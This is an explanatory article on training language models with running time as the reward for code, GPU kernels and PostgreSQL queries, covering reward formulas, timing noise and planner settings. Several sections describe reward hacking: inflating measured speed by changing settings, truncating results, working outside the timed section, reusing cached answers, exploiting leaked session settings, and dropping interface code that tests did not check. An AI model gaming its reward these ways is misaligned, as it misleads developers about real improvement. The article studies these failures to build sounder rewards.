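# Running time as a reward in reinforcement learning for code and database queries: can a model win by changing settings?

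## What does it mean to train a model on speed?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a rule assigns it a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers have used this method to improve language models at mathematics and programming, and some now use it to train models to write programs and database queries that run fast. The score is then often based on the measured running time of the program or query.

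Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs, and they call the number the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates both with a thermostat. The policy is the rule that turns the heater on or off at a given temperature, and the reward is one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The heater switches at random at first, but over many trials the switching that earns points becomes more frequent, until the rule is sensible. The process is usually shorter for a language model, which reads a prompt, writes one complete answer, and gets a single reward for the whole answer.

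### One pass of training

Suppose a model is asked to rewrite a program that takes six seconds so that it runs faster. The model writes four candidates, and a testing system runs each one, checks its answers and records the time. The reward is the speedup, which is the old running time divided by the new one, but a program with wrong answers gets a reward of zero. The numbers are invented and real reward formulas are more elaborate, but the procedure is the usual one.

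| Candidate | Answers | Running time | Reward | Score relative to the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | correct | 2 s | 3 | +1.34 |
| B | correct | 3 s | 2 | +0.45 |
| C | correct | 6 s | 1 | −0.45 |
| D | wrong | 1 s | 0 | −1.34 |

The last column comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO takes each output's reward, subtracts the average reward of all outputs sampled for the same task (here 1.5), and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of spread (here about 1.1). The older method needed a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, compared with four in this example.

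The update then shifts the model's weights slightly, so that outputs with a positive relative score become more likely and those with a negative score become less likely. A score of zero has no effect. So the model will write more programs like A and fewer like D. Training repeats this many times, on other tasks and on the same ones again.

The update makes candidate C less likely, even though it is a correct program, because two others in its group ran faster. A pass-or-fail reward would have given A, B and C the same score. Once all four candidates passed, every relative score under that reward would be zero, and the model would learn nothing more from the task. A reward for speed still separates the candidates when all of them are correct.

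The update also uses only the measured running times, so training reinforces whatever made candidate A fast, whether that was a clever algorithm or something else.

### Why trainers use running time

A computer can measure how fast code runs without a human judge. In the best-known form of reinforcement learning for language models, people compare answers and a second model learns to imitate their preferences, which is slow and expensive. *MusaCoder* (2026) trains models to write kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which most AI models run. Its reward comes entirely from automatic checks of whether the code compiles, gives right answers and runs fast.

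Kernels also show why trainers do not simply have a model copy good examples, since few are available. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) reports over 96 million samples in the Python portion of one large public code collection, against 18,162 in a dataset built for kernel generation. Most of the best kernels belong to companies that do not publish them. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form the chip can run, can produce any number of kernels, but a model trained to imitate one will tend to be no better than the compiler. Reinforcement learning needs only the task and a way to measure the result.

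Speed is also an attractive training goal because correct code is often slow. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) collects several measurements of this gap. On a benchmark that asks for faster versions of real software, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, produced correct changes 81% of the time but captured only 4.1% of the speedup that human experts had achieved. On a set of programming problems, another model's success rate fell from 70.0% to 43.5% when the running time of its solutions also had to grow as slowly with input size as that of the best known solutions. Training on correctness alone had not closed the gap. *Kevin* (2025), another kernel-writing project, also contrasts speedup with pass-or-fail tasks, because speedup is a continuous goal and a correct kernel can usually be made faster.

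Training on speed can work. When Chambon and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, 50.4% of its solutions were both correct and in the faster half of human submissions, against 30.7% for the same model trained on correctness only. This took a good deal of engineering. Their first attempt, which simply added running time to the reward, barely made the programs faster. Tehrani and colleagues, who work at Makora, a vendor of tools for writing kernels, report more mixed results on that task. After training, GPT-5 beat a standard compiler on 21.8% of problems with a single attempt, up from 14.8%, but its kernels still ran on average at about 0.81 times the speed of the compiler's.

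### Programs and queries

In code, the model either writes a program from scratch or improves an existing one. Chambon and colleagues study the harder, from-scratch task, where the model must choose an algorithm before seeing any running times. In kernel work, the model usually receives a reference implementation in PyTorch, a common library for building neural networks, and writes a replacement that must compute the same thing. The *Kevin* model gets several turns at each kernel.

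Databases differ from other code in that a query written in SQL, the standard database language, describes which rows to return but not how to find them. A part of the database called the query planner, or query optimizer, chooses the method. *Planner/Optimizer*, from the documentation for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, explains that the system can carry out one query in many ways with the same results, and that the planner looks for the best one. The chosen method is called the execution plan. It is a sequence of steps such as scans that read tables, joins that match rows from different tables, and sorts.

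A model trained on speed can therefore make a query faster in three ways. It can rewrite the SQL itself. It can add a hint, an instruction that forces or forbids part of the plan for that one query; pg_hint_plan (2026), an add-on for PostgreSQL, reads such hints from comments in the SQL text. Or it can change a configuration value, which alters how the planner behaves or what resources the database may use. Database engineers do all three by hand, and the number of tools for this keeps growing. PostgreSQL 19, released in November, added an extension that gives users more control over the choice of plan (PostgreSQL, 2026).

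### One query, several plans

A small example comes from PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN*, the page of the manual on reading plans. It uses two test tables, `tenk1` with 10,000 rows and `onek` with 1,000. Written with an explicit `JOIN`, which does not change its meaning, the query is:

```sql
SELECT *
FROM tenk1
JOIN onek ON onek.unique2 = tenk1.unique2
WHERE tenk1.unique1 < 100;
```

The query takes the hundred rows of `tenk1` whose `unique1` value is below 100 and pairs each with the row of `onek` that has the same `unique2` value, if there is one. The database can do this pairing in at least three ways.

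A nested loop takes the hundred rows one at a time and searches `onek` for a match to each. If `onek` has no index (a sorted lookup structure, like a book's index), the database reads all 1,000 rows a hundred times, making 100,000 comparisons. A hash join puts the hundred rows into a lookup table in memory, then reads `onek` once, checking each of its 1,000 rows against the table. A merge join reads both tables in order of `unique2` and steps through them side by side. All three return the same rows, but the amount of work differs greatly.

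The fastest method depends on the data and the query. For a handful of rows and a good index, a nested loop is usually the fastest. For a similar query in the manual, the planner uses a nested loop when the filter matches ten rows and a hash join when it matches a hundred. Trying every plan would take longer than just running the query, so the planner calculates an estimated cost for each plan it considers and picks the plan with the lowest. The estimated cost is in arbitrary units, not seconds.

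For the query above, the planner picks a merge join with an estimated cost of about 233. The manual's example then turns off merge joins with `SET enable_mergejoin = off`, and the planner switches to a hash join with an estimated cost of about 344. The query and the rows it returns stay the same. The planner's estimates can be wrong, so someone has to run both plans to find out whether the hash join really takes longer.

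The difference hardly matters on tables this small, but it does on larger ones. In *Bao*, Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2021) switched off nested loops for queries from a standard collection of difficult joins. Query 16b ran three times faster, because the planner had underestimated how many rows it would have to match and wrongly chosen a nested loop. But query 24b ran almost fifty times slower under the same change.

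Bao is a learning system built on that observation. For each query, it chooses from a fixed set of hints, such as "no nested loops", runs the resulting plan, and uses the measured performance as its reward. It is a small neural network, not a language model, but it follows the same loop as in the table above, trying something, timing it, and doing more of what went well.

Timing queries during training is slow. Marcus and Papaemmanouil (2019), in *Towards a Hands-Free Query Optimizer through Deep Learning*, call running time the most natural measure of success, but note that a good plan may finish in seconds and a bad one in hours, and that an untrained policy produces mostly bad plans. When they tried running time as the reward for an early system of their own, its first plans did not finish in any reasonable time. They used the planner's estimated cost instead, which is quick to compute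 but inherits all the planner's mistakes.

### What the clock leaves out

Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the reward without serving the purpose it stands for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the developers want. The two agree well enough at first, but they can diverge under strong training pressure, because the policy keeps moving towards whatever scores well, including outputs that nobody had in mind when they wrote the scoring rule. The survey counts an output as reward hacking whether it damages the intended goal or merely bypasses it.

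Wang and colleagues argue that automatic checks are also open to reward hacking, even though there is no human judge to flatter. They describe such checks as objective but narrow, giving the same score to very different behaviour. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same mark if they reach the same final answer. Kernel researchers have met this problem in practice. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes training in this area as often vulnerable to reward hacking, and Tehrani and colleagues built both a code analyser and a second model to look for it.

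Running time is an especially narrow score because it measures how long a run took, but not why. The question is whether a model can earn the reward by changing the conditions of the measurement, without producing a better program or query plan.

A model can reduce the measured running time in roughly four ways. It may find a better algorithm or plan, such as a hash join that reads `onek` once instead of a nested loop that reads it a hundred times. It may change the settings, for example by forbidding merge joins or letting the database use more memory. It may shrink the task. Adding `LIMIT 2` to another of the manual's example queries, so that the database stops after two rows, lowers the estimated cost from about 60 to about 14. Or it may make the measured time misleading, for example by doing the work outside the timed section or returning an answer saved from an earlier run.

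These four overlap. Query 16b belongs under two of them because it ran three times faster after a changed setting led the planner to a better plan. The same setting made query 24b almost fifty times slower. A policy trained only on queries like 16b could collect a high reward by switching nested loops off every time, and its reward would not reflect the slowdown on 24b.

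## How does a measured time become a reward?

Developers must choose a formula that converts a test run's time in seconds into a reward. The formula determines how much reward a huge measured speedup earns compared with a small one, and therefore how much one wrong measurement can distort training.

### Four formulas

The simplest reward is the speedup itself. It favours rare, huge gains. Making one program ten times faster and leaving nine unchanged earns an average reward of 1.9, the same as making all ten 1.9 times faster. The speedup also rewards gains more than it penalises equivalent losses. Doubling the speed raises the reward by 1, but halving it lowers the reward by only 0.5, so a change that is equally likely to do either averages 1.25 and looks like an improvement.

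*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) trains a model to translate C and PyTorch programs into GPU kernels, and uses the base-2 logarithm of the speedup as the reward. Each doubling of speed adds one point and each halving subtracts one, but the reward is limited to between −0.5 and 4, so a kernel gets nothing extra beyond a 16-fold speedup. The measured time is the median of five runs, although another passage of the paper says it is the average. A kernel loses some reward if its five times vary a lot.

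The penalties can rank a wrong kernel above a correct but slow one. A kernel that compiles but fails some tests gets −2 times the share of tests it failed, so failing one test in five gives −0.4. A correct kernel that runs at less than about 70% of the original speed gets −0.5. The full reward also includes a score for the structure of the code, which could reverse this ranking or widen the gap.

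*Afterburner* (2025), which trains a model to improve existing programs, also limits the speed part of its reward to between −1 and 1 and gives less and less extra credit as gains become very large.

Chambon and colleagues use a percentile instead. They rank each program among stored human solutions to the same problem, so its score depends on how many solutions it beats, not on how much faster it is. A program three times faster than the baseline and one eighteen times faster may both come first. The method needs a pool of human solutions, which programming contests have and most database workloads lack.

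The last formula rewards fixed milestones. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a kernel −1 if it is wrong and 1 if it is correct. The reward rises to 2 if the kernel is also more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it is more than 5% faster than `torch.compile`, PyTorch's own compiler, as well. A kernel that is 6% faster than both gets the same reward as one that is ten times faster than both. They object to using raw speedup as the reward because outliers distort it and it favours easy kernels, since some operations leave far more room for improvement than others.

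### One false time among eight

Suppose GRPO samples eight programs for one task and rewards the raw speedup. Seven have true speedups of 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The eighth has a false measured speedup of 18, perhaps because of a trick in the program or a timing fault.

The eight rewards have an average of 3.29 and a standard deviation of 5.56. The false program's relative score, called its advantage, is (18 − 3.29) / 5.56, or about +2.65. The best honest program, with a speedup of 1.4, gets (1.4 − 3.29) / 5.56, or about −0.34, so training makes it less likely.

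The false time also hides most of the differences among the programs with true times. The one with no speedup gets an advantage of −0.41, hardly worse than −0.34. A false speedup of 1,800 would do little more damage than one of 18, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed the square root of seven, about 2.65.

Here is what happens to the same programs under some obvious repairs:

| Reward | Honest 1.0 | Honest 1.4 | False 18 |
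| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw speedup, without the false program | −1.49 | +1.72 | – |
| Raw speedup | −0.41 | −0.34 | +2.65 |
| Raw speedup, advantages clipped to ±1 | −0.41 | −0.34 | +1.00 |
| Logarithm | −0.56 | −0.19 | +2.63 |
| Logarithm, capped at 16-fold | −0.57 | −0.18 | +2.63 |
| One milestone, more than 5% faster | −2.65 | +0.38 | +0.38 |

Clipping the advantages weakens the push towards the false program, but it happens after the group average is subtracted, so the honest 1.4 still has an advantage of −0.34. Taking the logarithm shrinks 18 to 4.17, but it also shrinks 1.4 to 0.49, which is still below the group average of 0.73. A cap on the reward helps only if it is close to the honest results, and in practice nobody knows in advance where those will lie. In this group, the honest 1.4 would get a positive advantage with a cap below about 2.9 on the raw speedup, or below about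 4.6-fold if the reward is the logarithm.

The milestone does change the sign of the advantage for most of the honest programs. Seven of the eight programs, including the false one, are more than 5% faster than the baseline, so they all get the same small positive advantage. The false program gets no more reward than the honest ones that pass, but the honest program with a speedup of 1.4 also gets no more than the one with 1.1. A percentile threshold works the same way if the good honest programs pass it. If only the false program passes, the reward again separates one program from the other seven, and every honest program gets an advantage of −0.38.

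The lasting harm from a false time depends on its cause. A random fault affects a different program each time, so it mostly wastes training. If something in the code causes the false time, the model can write that code again, and every group that contains it pushes the model in the same direction.

### Milestones against the raw ratio

Dai and colleagues tested their milestones against a raw speedup reward. They trained a second model that received the `torch.compile` time divided by the kernel's time for a correct kernel, and −1 for a wrong one. They compared the two models on 250 problems from KernelBench, a standard collection of kernel-writing tasks.

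| Result on KernelBench | Trained on raw speedup | Trained on milestones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct kernels | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Correct and faster than ordinary PyTorch | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| Correct and faster than `torch.compile` | 60.4% | 96.8% |
| Average speedup over ordinary PyTorch | 1.70 | 2.60 |
| Average speedup over `torch.compile` | 1.25 | 2.11 |

Both models nearly always write correct kernels, so the difference is in speed. The model that earned nothing extra for speedups beyond 5% achieved the larger average speedup. Dai and colleagues think a policy learns more reliably from clear targets than from noisy ratios of running times.

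That's plausible, but the experiment changes several things at once. The milestone reward has an upper limit, ignores small differences, and uses ordinary PyTorch as a second baseline. Any of these could explain part of the gain. The eight-program example also doesn't apply exactly, because Dai and colleagues used the older method, in which a second model predicts the expected reward. A few huge ratios could still distort those predictions, though.

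Each result in the table also comes from the fastest kernel the model produced in up to 200 turns on a problem. Selecting the fastest kernel inflates the speedups in both columns, and it's unlikely to account for the large gap between 60.4% and 96.8%.

### Wrong times without cheating

A measured time can be badly wrong even when the program does nothing to manipulate it. The best evidence comes from Chambon and colleagues, whose first testing system ran programs on the same machines that were generating the model's answers. They reran unchanged programs on 23 problems, 425 times in all, and ranked each run against a fixed list of times from human-written programs. On average, a program's best and worst ranks were 41 percentage points apart, enough to move it from about the fastest 30% to about the slowest 30%.

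Adding background work equal to twice the machine's processor capacity raised the number of timing jobs that failed to finish from 294 to 613, out of 724.

The order of the runs also affects the measured time. That testing system ran a program's tests one after another in a single process, so libraries and data loaded for one test could speed up the next. The problem is worse in databases, because the first query to use a table may have to read it from disk, while the next one finds it in memory (a warm cache). If a tester always times the baseline first, an exact copy of the baseline query can look several times faster. The opposite order makes a real improvement look like a slowdown. Dai and colleagues reduce such errors by running each kernel a few times before timing it, averaging several timed runs, and giving each job sole use of its GPU.

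Some tests are too short to time accurately. Suppose starting and managing a run adds 53 milliseconds, roughly the fixed overhead that Chambon and colleagues estimated for their later testing system. If a program takes 20 milliseconds and its replacement takes 10, the true speedup is 2, but the measured one is 73 / 63, or about 1.16. A random delay of a few tens of milliseconds would then outweigh the 10-millisecond improvement. On LiveCodeBench, a widely used set of programming problems, 53 milliseconds was at least half of the measured time in 76% of runs. Chambon and colleagues also cite an earlier project that measured a 1.91-fold speedup between identical pieces of code.

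*Afterburner* treats noise as less of a problem and suggests that a moderate amount can help GRPO, because it keeps the rewards within a group from all being equal. The model learns nothing from equal rewards, but it also learns nothing useful from differences caused only by noise, so this seems a weak reason to tolerate noisy timing.

### Picking the fastest result

Picking the fastest of several measured times introduces a bias, even if the noise averages out to zero. Suppose 16 programs are equally fast, and their measured times vary randomly around the same true time with a standard deviation of 5%. If the noise is normally distributed, the lowest of the 16 measurements is on average 1.77 standard deviations below the true time, so the winning program looks about 9% faster than it is.

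The winner's false gain grows with the number of candidates, reaching about 12.5% with 100. Averaging five independent runs of each program cuts the noise to 2.2% and the false gain to about 4%. Timing the winner again and using only the new time removes the bias.

Milestones have the same weakness. With 5% noise, a kernel exactly as fast as the baseline has a 16% chance of appearing more than 5% faster. In a group of 16 such kernels, there is a 94% chance that at least one passes, and GRPO then rewards it for luck. Over many groups, these lucky passes are spread evenly across the kernels, so they slow learning more than they misdirect it. But a program whose times vary more than usual will pass an undeserved milestone more often than a steady program of the same speed. Mahmud and colleagues penalize variable times, which reduces this advantage.

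### Making running time trainable

Chambon and colleagues responded to these problems by rebuilding nearly every step between the program and the update, starting with the tests. The 12,275 contest problems in their source collection came with tests meant to catch wrong answers, and these tests took an average of 0.088 seconds per run on the final training problems. The team had a language model write small programs that generate new inputs, including some near the largest size each problem allows. They took the expected outputs from human solutions that agreed with one another, not from the model.

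After removing doubtful tests and mislabelled solutions, they had 2,723 problems. They kept the 1,302 whose new tests differed enough in running time, using 1,000 for training and 302 for testing. On the training problems, the new speed tests took 0.334 seconds on average, and the slowest 1% took more than 3.7 seconds.

In a shorter training run on the selected problems with a percentile reward, 16.1% of the model's programs were correct and among the fastest 30% of human solutions, compared with 9.1% when the team trained on the same number of rejected problems. The percentile formula still ranked programs on the rejected problems, but the tests showed little real difference in speed between those programs.

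Next they moved the timing to a separate service that runs each program in isolation, with its own processor cores and fixed limits on memory and time. Repeated timings of the same program on the same test still varied by about 9%. But each problem has about 120 speed tests, and once the team averaged over them, a program's rank typically varied by only two percentage points.

The service's speed also drifted, so the running times of new programs were not directly comparable with human times stored earlier. The team reran human solutions to 33 problems and found that they could correct the old times by multiplying them by 0.63 and adding 53 milliseconds. This raised the rank correlation between old and new measurements from 0.54 to 0.96.

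When the service fails to return a result, the system may run the program on the training machine instead. It uses this local run to judge correctness, but never to measure speed. If the program passes a speed test there, the system records the maximum time of ten seconds. If the system recorded the local time instead, a program that used too much memory for the service could get a short time, and the model would receive a higher reward for worse code.

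#### Correctness before speed

Chambon and colleagues then compared ways of combining correctness and speed. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on the 302 test problems. Each number is the percentage of single attempts that succeed, and the last two columns also require the program to be correct.

| Reward in training | Correct | In the faster half of human solutions | In the fastest 30% |
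| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| Correctness only, with new tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| Raw running time, original tests | 44.9 | 18.9 | 8.3 |
| Raw running time, new tests | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 |
| Speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Separate credit for correctness and speed, added up | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| Correctness first, then graded percentile | 47.6 | 24.3 | 12.7 |
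| All or nothing: correct and in the fastest 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |

When trained on speed alone, the model lost its ability to solve the problems. Adding separate rewards for correctness and speed also worked badly, because a fast but wrong program still received some reward. *Afterburner* adds its rewards in a similar way, and Chambon and colleagues note that the percentage of its solutions that were slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 7.33%.

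The raw running-time reward went only to correct programs, so it didn't have that flaw. It still produced little gain, even with the new tests, and it reduced correctness somewhat.

The best reward was also the crudest. It gave 1 to a correct program that ranked in the fastest 30% and −1 to any other program, whether slow or wrong. Chambon and colleagues believe that coarse rewards filter out timing noise before it reaches the model. The *CUDA Agent* result also suggests that coarse rewards work better, on a different task and with a different training method. With such rewards, however, many groups contain only successes or only failures, and the model learns nothing from them. Early in training, this was true of 40–50% of groups.

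Scores in the "faster half" column vary by about 1.4 points either way across repeated training runs on this model. Chance could therefore easily explain the difference between 18.0 and 18.9, but not the rise to 31.3.

#### Changes to GRPO

The team also changed the update itself, in five ways:

- They sampled more programs for each problem, 16 in the main runs, so that fewer groups had identical rewards.
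- They used larger batches, which average out more noise. This improved the score for the faster half by up to 35%, and for the fastest 30% by up to 60%.
- They stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because the division can give a group with one lucky timing as much weight as a group with real differences.
- They changed how the update accounts for the length of an answer. The usual method penalises long wrong answers too little.
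- They discarded results more than 30 updates old, because the testing service might have changed speed since then. This added about 5% to the scores.

The third change would not help the honest program in the example of eight, because its speedup of 1.4 is still below the average of 3.29, whatever GRPO divides by. The all-or-nothing reward, by contrast, limits how much reward a program can get from a false time.

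#### How large are the gains?

The recipe also worked on larger models. For CWM 32B, a code model from Meta, the share of programs in the fastest 30% rose from 13.7% to 30.9%, while the share of correct programs barely changed, from 69.8% to 70.2%. *Making Execution Time a Trainable Reward for Code Generation*, a conference paper, reports a rise from 18.1% to 27.7% on a speed-conditioned score for the same 7B model. Its method is so similar to this recipe that the result adds little independent support.

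On LiveCodeBench, which was not used in training, the results are more mixed. The speed-trained CWM model's typical correct program was faster than the correctness-trained model's in 82.9% of comparisons. But its correctness was lower, at 53.9% versus 56.4% overall and 25.8% versus 29.8% on hard problems. Chambon and colleagues point out that the benchmark's small tests don't reward efficient code, and that the correctness gap nearly closes when each model gets ten attempts.

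The absolute percentages depend heavily on how the drift is corrected. When the team rescored the same programs from one model using different plausible corrections, the share in the fastest 10% fell from 41.1% to 5.8%. The order of the training methods stayed much the same, so comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than the absolute percentages.

To find out where the speed came from, the team also took each model's fastest correct program out of 20 and had another language model classify the differences. It was able to classify 174 pairs. In 47% of them, the speed-trained model's program was faster because it read input and wrote output more efficiently, and in 34% because of small savings such as tighter loops. Mathematical shortcuts, better data structures and better algorithms together made up about 15%.

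In 13% of the pairs, the running time of the speed-trained model's code also grew more slowly with input size than that of the correctness-trained model's code. The same was true of the best human solutions in 22% of their comparisons with the correctness-trained model. The abstract on Meta's website gives 14% and 28%, but the model's rate is roughly half the human rate in both sets of figures.

Faster input handling is a real gain, but probably not what most people mean by a better algorithm. The trained models also tended to leave out class wrappers and other interface code that a testing program may expect. The training tests accepted programs without this code, and leaving it out saved time.

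### Training methods that tolerate reward errors

In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) also suspect that dividing by the standard deviation causes problems. They compared GRPO with RLOO, which scores each output against the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They measured the number of instructions the processor carried out rather than clock time, because the count varies much less between runs. The count misses time that a program spends waiting, for example for a disk, so it would suit database queries poorly.

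Their reward gives the slowest correct program in a group 1 point and the fastest up to 2. If the running times hardly differ, the fastest gets only slightly more than 1. The table averages their results for a 7B code model over two benchmarks, each with its own efficiency score.

| Training | Correct on the first attempt | Efficiency score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.4% | 76.2 |
| GRPO | 84.4% | 81.6 |
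| RLOO | 86.2% | 79.0 |
| Correctness first, then RLOO | 87.6% | 83.9 |

GRPO made programs efficient more quickly than RLOO, but the correctness of its programs began to fall later in training, while RLOO's held up better. Feng and colleagues tentatively suggest that GRPO's normalisation magnifies errors in the efficiency reward. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because when all the programs in a group are correct and nearly equal in speed, their rewards are nearly equal too. GRPO divides the differences between those rewards by a tiny standard deviation, which makes them large whether or not they are real, while RLOO leaves them small.

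The gap in correctness is under two points and was measured on one small model, so it's only modest evidence for RLOO. The two-stage method in the last row produced a larger improvement. It first trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly to improve correctness, then uses RLOO to reward efficiency.

Even RLOO would give the best real program a negative score in the group with the false speedup of 18. It would compare that program's speedup of 1.4 with the average of the other seven, which is 3.56.

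## What can a database setting do to a query's running time?

A query's running time depends on its execution plan and on the memory and processors the plan can use. Settings can change all of these without changing the SQL. PostgreSQL has dozens of such settings, and an ordinary user can change most of the important ones with a one-line command.

### Switching a method off

The simplest settings are switches for the individual methods the planner can use. For example, `enable_nestloop` controls nested loops, and `enable_seqscan` controls sequential scans, which read a table from start to finish. Nearly all the switches are on by default. PostgreSQL's manual page on these settings, *Query Planning*, describes the switches as a crude and temporary way to avoid a bad plan, and recommends adjusting the cost parameters or collecting better statistics instead.

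The planner can still use a method that has been switched off. If a table has no index, the planner has to use a sequential scan. It also sometimes has to use a nested loop. The blog post *all your gucs in a row enable nestloop* explains that hash joins and merge joins can only match equal values, while a nested loop can test any condition, such as whether one date comes before another.

PostgreSQL has changed how it handles plans that use a switched-off method. Older versions added a huge penalty to the plan's estimated cost, according to *Doc* (Albe and Rowley, 2024), a note on a change to the manual. Recent versions label the step as disabled instead. In an example from the PostgreSQL manual, someone switches off sequential scans and then reads a table that has no index. The planner still chooses a sequential scan, at an ordinary estimated cost of 21.30, and adds the line `Disabled: true`.

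A useless switch used to raise the estimated cost enormously but no longer affects it. During training, a model could therefore add useless switches to its answers without losing reward, whether the reward came from estimated cost or measured time.

If there is an alternative, the switch forces the planner to use it, even when it is worse. In another of the manual's examples, a query searches a table of seven rows. The planner chooses a sequential scan, which takes 0.033 milliseconds. With sequential scans switched off, it uses an index, and the search takes 0.098 milliseconds, about three times as long.

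PostgreSQL 19's `pg_plan_advice` extension offers finer control by letting a user insist on particular choices within a plan. Robert Haas, who added it, warned in a message reproduced in *Waiting for PostgreSQL 19* (2026) that "terrible outcomes are possible".

### Changing the assumed costs

Cost parameters work less directly. They tell the planner how expensive each elementary operation is. The main ones are:

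| Parameter | Operation | Default cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `seq_page_cost` | reading a page in sequence | 1.0 |
| `random_page_cost` | reading a page out of sequence | 4.0 |
| `cpu_tuple_cost` | processing a row | 0.01 |
| `cpu_index_tuple_cost` | processing an index entry | 0.005 |
| `cpu_operator_cost` | applying an operator or function, such as a comparison | 0.0025 |

A page is a block of stored data, normally 8 kilobytes. The manual's test table `tenk1` has 345 pages and 10,000 rows, so the estimated cost of reading all of it is 345 × 1.0 + 10,000 × 0.01, or 445. Checking a condition on every row adds 10,000 × 0.0025, or 25, for a total of 470.

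Now take a larger table with 10,000 pages and a million rows, and a query that needs only a few thousand of the rows. The planner can read the whole table and check each row:

10,000 × 1.0 + 1,000,000 × 0.01 + 1,000,000 × 0.0025 = 22,500

The database can instead find the rows through an index and fetch the 6,000 pages that contain them, in no particular order. Leaving out the smaller amounts for reading the index and processing the rows, the planner's estimate is 6,000 × 4.0, or 24,000. The estimate for the full scan is slightly lower, so the planner chooses the full scan.

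Lowering `random_page_cost` to 1.1, a common choice for solid-state drives, reduces the estimated cost of the index scan to 6,600, and the planner switches to the index scan. The switch happens when the setting reaches 3.75, not far below the default.

Whether the query gets faster depends on where the data is. Suppose the table is on a hard disk that takes 5 milliseconds for each random read and reads 160 megabytes per second sequentially. The full scan reads about 80 megabytes in half a second, while the index scan takes 30 seconds. If the whole table is already in memory, random reads take almost no extra time, and the index scan will probably be faster because it processes thousands of rows instead of a million.

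The default of 4.0 is a compromise between these situations. PostgreSQL's developers note that a random read from storage normally takes much more than four times as long as a sequential one, but they assume most random reads will find their page in memory. They also warn that changing cost parameters based on a few experiments is "very risky", because the values should suit the whole mix of queries on a server.

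Another setting, `effective_cache_size`, is the planner's assumption about how much memory is available for keeping table data. Raising it makes index scans more likely but does not reserve any memory. If a model set it to a terabyte on a small machine, only the planner's estimates and choice of plan would change.

### Memory and parallel workers

Some settings give a query more resources. The most important is `work_mem`, the memory a sort or hash operation may use before it writes temporary files to disk. The default is 4 megabytes. For hash operations, PostgreSQL multiplies this limit by `hash_mem_multiplier`, normally 2, so a hash join can use 8 megabytes.

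The limit applies to each operation separately, and PostgreSQL's developers caution that total use can be many times the value of `work_mem`. At the default setting, a query with two sorts and three hash joins, all active at once, can use up to 2 × 4 + 3 × 8 = 32 megabytes. If `work_mem` is 256 megabytes, the same query can use up to 2 gigabytes, and twenty users running it at once could need 40 gigabytes. A test that runs one query at a time would show the faster sorts and joins but not the shortage of memory.

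More memory speeds up an operation only if it was short of memory. One sort in the manual's examples needs 74 kilobytes, so a higher limit would not make it faster.

Even a planner switch can increase memory use. `enable_partitionwise_join` lets the planner join large tables piece by piece if they are stored in matching partitions. It is off by default, partly because more partitions can mean more operations, each with its own memory allowance.

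PostgreSQL can also divide a query among several processes, called parallel workers, and collect their results in a step called a gather. The limit on the number of workers applies to each gather step, and *workers of the world unite*, a blog post on configuring parallel workers, points out that a complex query can have more than one gather step.

Starting workers takes time, so the planner normally reserves them for large jobs. It assumes a cost of 1,000 for launching them and 0.1 for each row they pass back, and it does not consider parallel scans of tables smaller than 8 megabytes. In an example from the manual, setting all three values to zero for a small join lowers the estimated cost from 118.50 to 70.96 but raises the execution time from 0.073 to 11.858 milliseconds, about 160 times as long. The join takes about 0.3 milliseconds in each process, and nearly all the rest is overhead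 from using workers.

### One statement, one session or the whole server

A setting can also affect queries other than the one it was meant for. A hint from pg_hint_plan applies to a single statement. A value set with `SET LOCAL` lasts until the end of the current transaction, a group of statements run as a unit. PostgreSQL's *SET* specifies that a value set with plain `SET` lasts for the whole session, until the connection to the database closes. An administrator can also attach a setting to a user account or a database (both listed in *all your gucs in a row enable presorted aggregate*), or apply it to the whole server through the configuration file.

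Plain `SET` is the most likely to spoil a training run, because a testing system may send many queries over one connection to save time. Suppose it does so with the two queries from *Bao*, 16b and 24b, which respond in opposite ways to switching off nested loops:

```sql
SET enable_nestloop = off;
-- Candidate for query 16b: runs three times faster.

-- Baseline for query 24b, same connection:
-- runs almost fifty times slower.

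SET enable_nestloop = on;
-- Candidate for query 24b: runs at its normal speed.
```

The last candidate has a measured speedup of almost 50 times, but it only undoes a setting left over from an earlier test. A model often rewarded for this would learn to begin its answers with `SET enable_nestloop = on`, which does nothing on a server with default settings.

Leaks also give credit to the wrong candidates within a group. Suppose the system tests four candidates for query 16b in order, and only the second switches off nested loops. The third and fourth inherit the setting, so the speedups are 1, 3, 3 and 3. GRPO gives the first candidate an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58. If the first and third are identical, a single update pushes the probability of the same text both down and up.

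Opening a new connection for each run prevents both problems, as long as the candidate can't change settings for its user account, the database or the server. Another method is to run each candidate inside a transaction and then roll the transaction back, which in PostgreSQL also undoes any `SET` command issued there. But if the candidate can end the transaction itself, its settings can last for the rest of the session.

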